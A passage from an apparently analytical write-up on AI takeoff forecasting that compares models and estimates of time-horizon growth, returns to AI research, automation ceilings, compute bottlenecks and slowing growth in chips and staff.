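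Both sides would need to know how progress reduces an AI's error rate. Suppose that an AI has a 2% chance of ruining a project in each hour of work. Reducing this to 1% doubles its time horizon, and reducing it to zero makes the horizon infinite. If progress removes the same number of percentage points each year, the horizon grows superexponentially and becomes infinite on a definite date. If progress instead halves the remaining error rate each year, the horizon doubles every year indefinitely. General skills could produce either pattern.

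The argument from infinite horizons therefore supports a d below 1 at some stage, provided that AI becomes better than people at tasks of every length. It doesn't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the forecast depends on both. Growth could remain close to exponential until shortly before horizons become infinite. Lifland and Kokotajlo think such a sudden change is unlikely. They still give superexponential growth substantial weight, and Lifland said his original 45% had been too low.

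They also conceded several points. titotal had found a bug that made AI speed up research too early in the simulation, and correcting it delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by about 9 months. These corrections, along with changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

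### Curves that fit the same data

titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the AI 2027 type of curve, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. In the other, growth sped up more gently and never reached infinity. Both fitted about equally well, and better than the curves in the AI 2027 model. By 2030 the horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other.

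titotal then drew six curves for which someone could make a plausible case, and endorsed none of them. The table gives the dates when each would reach Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds.

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 curve, including AI's help with research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
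| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog. They agreed that many curves fit the data, and put more weight on their conceptual arguments.

After the AI Futures Model came out, titotal wrote in a forum comment that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year, while AI 2027's superexponential prediction had not. The 2026 measurements support only part of this claim. The next table shows what four simple curves predict for May 2026 and March 2028. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of 3.1 hours appeared on METR's tracker in May 2026. All four curves start from 15 minutes in March 2025 and leave out AI's help with research.

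| Curve | May 2026 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.0 hours | 9 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2.2 hours | 64 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, d = 0.9 | 2.9 hours | 5 work-years |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.0 hours | 1.9 work-months |

The 7-month trend from METR's original paper gave a value that was too low by a factor of three. The full AI 2027 curve that titotal drew was much too high, reaching 1.5 months, or 250 hours, by the middle of 2026, though part of that error came from the bug. The superexponential curve that leaves out AI's help with research comes closest of the four to the measured value, but steady doubling every 4 months comes nearly as close, at 2.8 hours. METR also changed its tasks and its fitting method between the two measurements, so a difference of a few tenths of an hour isn't meaningful. An exponential has held up, though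 a faster one than METR first published, and the data are also consistent with a curve that goes to infinity before 2029.

### The factor in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model measures each doubling of the time horizon by the orders of magnitude of effective compute it requires, whereas the AI 2027 model measured it in months. Each doubling requires d times as many orders of magnitude as the one before. This separates how much easier doublings become from how much faster research gets. If AI speeds up the growth of effective compute, the horizon doubles sooner in calendar time even with d = 1. If the supply of compute grows more slowly, doublings take longer.

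Suppose, as an invented example, that the first doubling takes half an order of magnitude of effective compute and the automated coder is 16 doublings away. Reaching it takes 4.6 orders of magnitude with d = 0.92, 8 with d = 1, and nearly 12 with d = 1.05. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, these would also be the waits in years. If growth instead slowed to half an order of magnitude a year after the first four years, the waits would be about 5, 12 and 20 years. The gaps widen because with d = 0.92 most of the required growth happens before the slowdown, while with the higher values half or more of it is still to come.

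The real model behaves similarly. In his February 2026 note for METR, Kwa found that changing the doubling-difficulty factor alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A user of the model's website who set d to 1 and changed nothing else got 2042, eight years later than Kokotajlo's exponential run with his own settings. The factor affects the takeoff duration after that milestone less directly.

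The AI Futures Project chose 0.92 as its median for d. Lifland had tested his intuitions beforehand by estimating how hard some jumps in time horizon would be, without looking at the values of d his answers implied. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 hours with the jump from 1 to 4 weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years gave about 0.7. With a first doubling of 6 months and 16 doublings, a d of 0.93 gives a wait of 4.9 years, and a d of 0.7 gives 1.7 years. He does not treat the estimates as strong evidence but thinks little better is available.

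Lifland's two answers also suggest that d is not constant. He expects substantial acceleration to begin at task lengths between weeks and months. If he is right, a curve with a single d would overstate the acceleration at short horizons and understate it at long ones. He tried other curves but found none about as simple that fitted his intuitions better.

### Why the data can't determine d

A forecaster can estimate d only by seeing how much doublings shorten, and the data contain few doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months and d is 0.92, the fourth takes 3.5 months. METR's confidence interval for the average doubling time since 2023 is nearly two months wide, so the data barely determine the average, let alone a change of one month within the period. In June 2025, titotal had only 11 METR data points and agreed with METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential.

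If d has been constant, past data rule out extreme values of it. With d = 0.7 and a present doubling time of 5.5 months, the doubling eight steps earlier would have taken about 8 years, but METR's record starts in 2019 and contains more than eight doublings. With d = 0.92, the same doubling would have taken under 11 months. But if d changes with the time horizon, as Lifland expects, it could have been close to 1 until now and still fall to 0.7 later.

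Even a clear acceleration could have several causes. AI companies may have spent more on training, a new method such as reinforcement learning may have given a one-off boost, or AI may have started to speed up research. None of these implies that longer horizons are inherently easier to double. To tell the causes apart, a forecaster needs to know how fast effective compute grew, but estimates of software efficiency differ too much to establish this. A modeller who treats the same speed-up as evidence both for a low d and for AI's help with research counts it twice.

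The scale's units may also be uneven. If the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes was unusually easy, as Fithian's reanalysis suggests, the horizon could have doubled quickly there and more slowly afterwards without any change in the pace of AI progress. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the factor from it. An AI's horizon depends on who the human testers were, how much they knew about the task and what counts as success, and nobody has fixed these conditions for horizons of several years.

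Lifland's reasons for a low d apply mainly to tasks that take weeks or longer, and METR's suite up to May 2026 had no tasks that long. A forecaster who estimates d from METR's measurements has to assume that the tasks AIs have been tested on resemble the longer tasks where he expects the trend to change.

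## Returns to research and whether progress feeds on itself

Besides the doubling-difficulty factor, a takeoff forecast needs an estimate of how fast effective compute will grow once AI does the research. If the stock of chips is fixed, all growth must come from software, and better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

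### The equation for software progress

Most models of the loop adapt an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of technological progress:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and dS/dt is the rate at which software improves. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves.

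Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, R^λ × S^(−β). If this rate is steady, growth in R^λ must exactly offset growth in S^β. So λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software, and

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R makes dS/dt proportional to S^(1+λ−β), and the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Each time software efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 1, β equals 1/r, and the ratio of each doubling's length to the one before is

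b = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, b is also 1 and every doubling takes the same time. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The sum from the previous section also applies here, with b in place of d. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | b | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 years | 164 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | 20 years |
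| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain, and twenty are roughly a millionfold gain. A millionfold gain is the low end of Forethought's range for how much more software can improve.

An error in r matters most when r is near 1. There, a change of 0.01 moves the tenth doubling by nearly four months and the twentieth by about 16 months. Changing r from 1.5 to 2.0, which is fifty times as large a change, moves the tenth doubling by only 13 months.

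The kind of outcome also changes. With r = 0.9, ten doublings take 14.5 years and twenty take 46, and each is slower than the last, so keeping progress fast soon requires more chips. With r = 1.1, ten doublings take 7.7 years and twenty take 12, and the formula puts infinitely many in the first 16.4 years. No real process would follow the formula that far, because software has limits. But a forecaster who is unsure whether r is 0.9 or 1.1 doesn't know whether to expect an explosion or a slowdown, and the average of the two dates would describe neither outcome.

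The value of λ affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens. In general, b = 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), so a lower λ brings b closer to 1. With λ = 0.5 instead of 1, ten doublings take 5.2 years rather than 3.3 at r = 2.0, and 15 years rather than 24.6 at r = 0.8.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort over the same years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones. In Forethought's paper, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used evidence from computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated r for computer vision and for language models, and Ege Erdil and colleagues calculated it for computer chess. The last column shows what each central value implies if the first doubling takes a year.

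| Estimate | Field | r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 years |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. At the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, ten doublings take 2.5 years. At the bottom they take almost 18,000 years, so in practice software alone would not produce them. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of their range is above 1, close to the 60% chance of acceleration that Forethought reported.

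Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He divides the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year), by that of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). The efficiency figure pools four estimates that differ considerably. One is based on the price of running an AI that reaches a fixed score on a science benchmark, adjusted for cheaper hardware. It gives a rate of 1.17, which would make r 1.36. Another, from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives 0.09, which would make r about 0.1.

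Gundlach and colleagues found that most efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 paid off only because companies were also training larger models. Without those gains, efficiency improved just 2.6-fold in eleven years. If that figure applies to a company with a fixed stock of chips, software progress would slow drastically. However, companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and so had a reason to look for them.

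*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a central estimate of exactly 1 for r, because efficiency and research effort both triple each year. It also lists estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort triples each year, these imply values of r from 0.37 to 2.1.

The denominator of r, the growth of research effort, is uncertain too. Counting staff leaves out the computing power used for experiments and AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues would weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending, but AI companies don't publish those shares. The mix of inputs is also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than staff numbers suggest,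 estimates of r based on staff are too high.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* used r = 2.77 and r = 1.56. These give b = 0.64 and b = 0.78, so each doubling was 36% or 22% shorter than the one before. In the AI Futures Model, the median b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. This corresponds to r = 0.79 in the simple formula. However, b is below 1 in 38% of the model's simulations. With the *AI 2027* values, ten doublings take 2.7 to 4.2 times as long as the first one. With b = 1.2, they take 26 times as long.

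The AI Futures Model also includes growth in compute, so a run with b above 1 can still reach superintelligence, though this may not happen until more chips are available. The results therefore range from takeoffs that last months to accelerations that die out. With Lifland's settings, AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. In his own forecast, he raised the second figure to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

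In most of the fastest runs, research taste alone is enough to make each doubling shorter than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. By that stage AI does all the coding, and more coding labour adds little because compute for experiments is limited. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but it has to improve fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

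As an invented example, suppose that each doubling of software efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research effort as the last. If AI's taste has meanwhile improved enough to make each experiment worth 1.7 times as much, the next doubling takes 1.5/1.7 = 0.88 times as long as the last. If each experiment is worth only 1.25 times as much, the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long. In the standard equation's notation, with λ = 1, a fixed number of experiments and a value per experiment that grows as S^m, a taste-only singularity requires m > β.

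Past data on software progress are more informative about β than about m, because people did nearly all of that research and their taste did not improve each time software became more efficient. A forecaster can estimate β from these data but needs a separate estimate of how quickly AI will acquire taste.

### How much more research a better AI does

The simple formula assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that someone could measure, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

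r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate from the relationship between training compute and scores that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which means an increase of roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

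The economists write that they have "almost no evidence" on how much a slightly better AI adds to research productivity, which is what the condition depends on. Studies generally compare researchers working with AI to researchers working without it. As a rough check, the economists compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show any productivity gain from AI, so the check spreads the whole fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported in 2026 over those 16 points. The result is 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. This is below the 15% the condition requires, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

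However, the threshold depends on r. It drops from 15% to 8% with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, so the same 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate what the next point will add.

They suggest a second way to estimate the missing number, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a measure of how well better AI substitutes for more AI. Older data put this measure between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget wouldn't be enough. This is weak evidence against acceleration, because nobody outside the companies knows the real share and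 the measure combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

Research can also speed up once without the acceleration sustaining itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate is compatible with a b above 1, because AI could make research twice as fast and each doubling from that faster start could still take longer than the last.

Acceleration in software might not spread to everything AI does. Computers can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, so AI may become very good at this kind of optimisation before it improves at work that is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software efficiency could then accelerate without faster progress in the broader abilities that matter for the economy. In that case, a high r would not be enough for superintelligence, which also needs those broader abilities.

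### Two conditions instead of one

The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this view, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks, all necessary to some degree. At any given time, only people can do some of these tasks.

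AI can improve in efficiency, by producing more output from the same chips on tasks it can already do, or in capability, by doing a larger share of the tasks. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop helping because the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. Capability gains alone are not enough either, because they spread a fixed amount of computing power over more tasks without adding AI labour.

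Efficiency improvements and capability improvements have separate returns, and both have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The returns to efficiency are the usual r, estimated at 1.07. The returns to capability are the number of times the limit set by tasks only humans can do doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Tadepalli estimates the capability returns from METR's time horizons. If task lengths in AI research resemble those in METR's suite, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The calculation uses METR's doubling time since 2023 and counts only 46% of the growth, the share that an earlier study attributes to software rather than compute. After adjusting for how much a shortage of work on some tasks holds back the others, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The method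 uses only the growth rate of the time horizon, so it doesn't require an assumption about what horizon an automated coder needs, which is disputed. But it assumes that each doubling will keep automating the same fraction of the remaining work.

Capability returns and efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws. Only capability returns exceeded 1 in 37% of draws, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. Each had a median above 1, but the median of the smaller return in each draw was 0.99. A forecaster who checks whether only one of them exceeds 1 will therefore overestimate the chance of an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from the past.

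Efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of draws. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. At the central estimates, lowering the efficiency returns by just 6% would bring them to 1 and prevent an explosion in the model. Raising the capability returns would not affect the long-run acceleration.

This model leaves out the mechanism behind a taste-only singularity. If an AI chooses research directions better than any person could, the model counts it only as more efficient at that one task. The model also omits the compute needed for experiments. Its two conditions are therefore not a stricter version of the AI Futures Project's condition, and a forecaster could reasonably accept the pair and reject the AI Futures Project's condition, or the reverse.

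### The time it takes to go round the loop

All these formulas assume that better software immediately speeds up research. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, and often train that system for months before the system can do research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time taken by one cycle of this process the generation time.

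If the generation time is fixed, capability can grow faster than exponentially but cannot become infinite in a finite time, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Capability can reach infinity on a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many finish within four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink without limit.

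If every generation takes three months but each multiplies capability by a larger factor than the one before, the doubling time keeps shrinking while the generation time stays the same. A chart of shrinking doubling times therefore doesn't show that generations are getting shorter.

With r = 2.0, the tenth doubling would take only 16 days. If AI researchers benefit from better software only once every three months, when a new generation is ready, ten doublings take about 4.5 years instead of 3.3, and twenty take a little over 5 instead of 3.4. The delay is more than a year, but takeoff is still very fast. The length of a generation matters more for the date than whether the curve goes to infinity. A forecast that includes r but no generation time is therefore missing one of the numbers it depends on.

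Ord also shows that some of the dramatic results come from the form of the equation. When dS/dt is proportional to a power of S, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite on a definite date. If dS/dt is instead proportional to S × log(S), growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their total number grew. Faster-than-exponential growth that always stays finite is unusual in smooth equations like the standard one, but it is the normal result when the generation time is fixed.

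The meaning of r also varies between these papers. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the returns to research, λ/β. Both are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.5 and the returns to research are 2.

### Data that would narrow r

Researchers need precise growth rates to tell an r of 0.9 from an r of 1.1. If research effort triples every year, r is 0.9 when efficiency grows 2.7-fold and 1.1 when it grows 3.35-fold. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by much more than that, and Tadepalli considers this the measurement most worth improving. It accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulation, more than all the other inputs combined.

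AI companies already have much of the information. Cunningham and colleagues list what they could publish, including:

- The training compute of models released since 2024. Outsiders have to guess at it, and without it they can't separate better software from larger training runs.
- The efficiency of new methods at several scales, which would show how much of the gain would survive if compute stopped growing.
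- Spending on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, year by year, along with prices. This would replace staff numbers as the measure of research effort.
- The results of randomised trials in which some researchers get a more capable AI than others. These would measure the gain per point of capability directly.

The economists also propose a cheap survey. Research managers would estimate how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The answers would be subjective, but they would come from people who make decisions about staffing and compute.

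Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one. But it published only the overall shares, which Tadepalli could not use to check the estimate of capability returns against real research work.

Even exact estimates of r would come from years when people led the research and compute grew quickly, but the forecasts apply them to a period when AI does the research on a nearly fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns outside steady growth as future work. Until someone does this, r could change during takeoff in ways the historical data don't show.

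## Saturation points and bottlenecks

Most of the growth formulas so far have no upper limit, but takeoff models usually contain quantities that level off. The share of research tasks that AI can do may stop rising, compute for experiments may run short, the supply of chips and staff may grow more slowly, and software may approach the best possible. Modellers have to choose a level or a date for each of these limits, usually with little data.

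### The share of tasks AI can automate

As in Kwa's model, automating a fraction *f* of the work speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*) if AI's own tasks take almost no time. Going from 99% to 99.9% automation raises the speed-up from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes from the last few per cent, so a forecast depends on the shape of the automation curve near 100%.

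The AI Futures Project and Kwa both use a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

f = K / (1 + e^(−x))

K is the ceiling, and x is capability measured from the midpoint, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. Setting f to 1 shows when AI can do everything:

x = ln(1 / (K − 1))

The AI Futures Model sets K, the ceiling of its automation curve, at 1.05. The share of tasks automated can't exceed 100%, but a ceiling above 100% makes the curve reach 100% at a finite capability, ln 20 ≈ 3.0 units above the midpoint. With a ceiling of 1.01, it reaches 100% at ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units above the midpoint. Kwa's ceiling is exactly 1, so his curve never reaches 100%.

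In Kwa's model, one unit takes AI from 50% of the tasks to 73%. His range for how much effective compute must grow to achieve this includes a factor of e³, or about 20. With that value, AI needs the following growth in effective compute from the 50% midpoint.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling 1.05 | Ceiling 1.01 | Ceiling 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 216× | 548× | 729× |
| 99% | 4,500× | 121,000× | 970,000× |
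| 100% | 8,000× | 1,000,000× | never |

If effective compute grew 13-fold every year, lowering the ceiling from 1.05 to 1.01 would move full automation from 3.5 to 5.4 years after the midpoint, but would delay 90% automation by only about four months.

In his note for METR, Kwa calls the AI Futures Model's 105% ceiling "somewhat arbitrary". He chose his curve because it is the simplest one between 0 and 1, and because he expects each step of progress to automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. The speed-up keeps growing even as his curve flattens. With a ceiling of 1, the speed-up equals 1 + e^x, which is 21 at the point where the AI Futures Model's curve reaches full automation and 55 when x is one unit higher.

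A ceiling below 100% would be a much harder limit. If 5% of research always needed people, the speed-up could never exceed 20-fold. Both models assume that any task eventually becomes automatable, and Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes the same assumption in GATE.

In the AI Futures Model, lowering the ceiling brings the automated coder forward, whereas in the table it delays full automation. The difference arises because the model's time-horizon forecast already determines how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The modellers fit the automation curve so that it reaches 100% at that point and matches their estimate of how much AI helps with coding today, so a lower ceiling requires a steeper curve. Suppose AI now does 40% of coding tasks. Halfway to the automated coder, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, it would do 82% of them with a ceiling of 1.05 and 90% with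 a ceiling of 1.01. By the simple formula, the speed-up would be 5.5 with the higher ceiling and 10 with the lower one.

In both cases the ceiling matters for the automated coder and the last few years before it. It has little effect on the time from the automated coder to superintelligence, which depends mainly on research taste and compute.

### Scarce compute for experiments

Even a company with unlimited AI researchers has to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. How much this slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

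When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits the speed of research however much labour the company adds. Economists usually describe this with a formula in which C is compute, L is labour and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If both inputs have equal weight, research speed is

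(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased and compute stayed the same.

| σ | ρ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3× | 3.8× | 4.0× | 4× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 1.00 | 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | none |

Raising σ from 0.83 to 0.91 multiplies the maximum by 32 but makes almost no difference when labour has grown only tenfold.

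Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses this formula to examine an argument from economic data. Estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed of AI research at between about 2 and 100 times its present level. An estimate of −0.4 for US manufacturing would cap it at 6 times.

Davidson gives several reasons why these estimates may not apply:

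- They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. In a takeoff it could change by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers. AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster.
- Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips.
- Over longer periods, industries reorganise to use whatever is abundant, and estimates of ρ rise. AI researchers might manage this in days or weeks.

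He considers a maximum below 10 implausible, because abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But this range is based partly on his judgement about the maximum speed, so it can't be evidence for that maximum. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

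The AI Futures Model's median for ρ is −0.15. The model's 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2-fold to 201-fold, about as wide as the range from other industries.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, research compute and the rental price of chips. They measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. σ is the slope of that relationship on logarithmic scales.

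Using raw compute, they found σ = 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes. Because larger models may need larger experiments, they then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave σ = −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

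Both results come from the same trend, a fall in the share of spending that went to wages. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as happens when one input can replace the other. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the input is measured in these experiments instead, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

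The data are too weak to choose between these interpretations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second calculation, so σ reflects only differences in staff numbers.

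The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, but not by a statistically clear margin. They describe the results as qualitatively similar. In the equal-weight formula, however, 0.89 would limit research to about 325 times its present speed, whereas 2.58 implies no limit. In their model, a σ below 1 also prevents software from setting off an explosion by itself, unless ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider that exception implausible because it would allow even a fixed human staff to produce an explosion.

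Davidson had already questioned whether near-frontier experiments hold back progress. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer such experiments. Software progress has not slowed, which is evidence against a σ near zero. However, the leading companies may have acquired a larger share of the chips, so the world's supply doesn't show how many experiments they could run. The disagreement depends largely on whether researchers can predict what will work in a large model from experiments on small ones.

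The shortage of experiment compute matters most after AI has automated research and labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. With ρ between −0.2 and 0, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies research speed by about 3 throughout that range. A thousandfold increase multiplies it by 10 to 32, and a millionfold increase by 24 to 1,000. The shortage also has some effect earlier. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project estimates that including experiment compute pushed its forecast for the superhuman coder back by about a year compared with its *AI 2027* model.

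### How many researchers can work at once

A company with plenty of chips might still be unable to use all its AI researchers. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects that the usual growth models have no such limit. These models often include diminishing returns, for example through the exponent λ in the software equation, but in them enough researchers can still produce any speed of progress.

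*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others. AI research also has steps that must wait for others. More chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but they don't necessarily shorten each one. Researchers also have to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work.

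In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of two quantities, the effort available and the effort that current tools can coordinate. The second quantity can grow as the tools improve, and its growth determines what happens after AI automates research:

- If it keeps up with research effort, the usual models still apply.
- If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
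- If it grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential progress, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration.

Trammell expects AIs to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and results directly. That could greatly raise the saturation point at the moment of automation, though it wouldn't remove it. Researchers have barely studied how fast it would rise afterwards. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

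This limit hardly affects forecasts for the automated coder. It applies mainly to the takeoff afterwards, when the number of AI researchers could grow faster than anyone's ability to organise them.

### Slower growth in compute and staff

Compute and staff at AI companies have grown too quickly for the pace to last indefinitely, so modellers who fix these inputs in advance have to choose when growth slows. In Kwa's model, the yearly growth of compute drops from 2.6-fold to twofold in 2030, then falls gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. The workforce stops doubling in 2029 and grows by 10% a year after that.

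The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown from limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Its projections for compute and staff are lower than those in the *AI 2027* model, which moved its forecast for the superhuman coder back by about a year. Including experiment compute had roughly the same effect.

Larger computing projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess of about one extra year for each tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

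The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that without a transformative commercial success, investors can't fund the current pace of growth in training compute beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. The forecast depends on that condition because a company with fast-growing revenue could keep buying chips.

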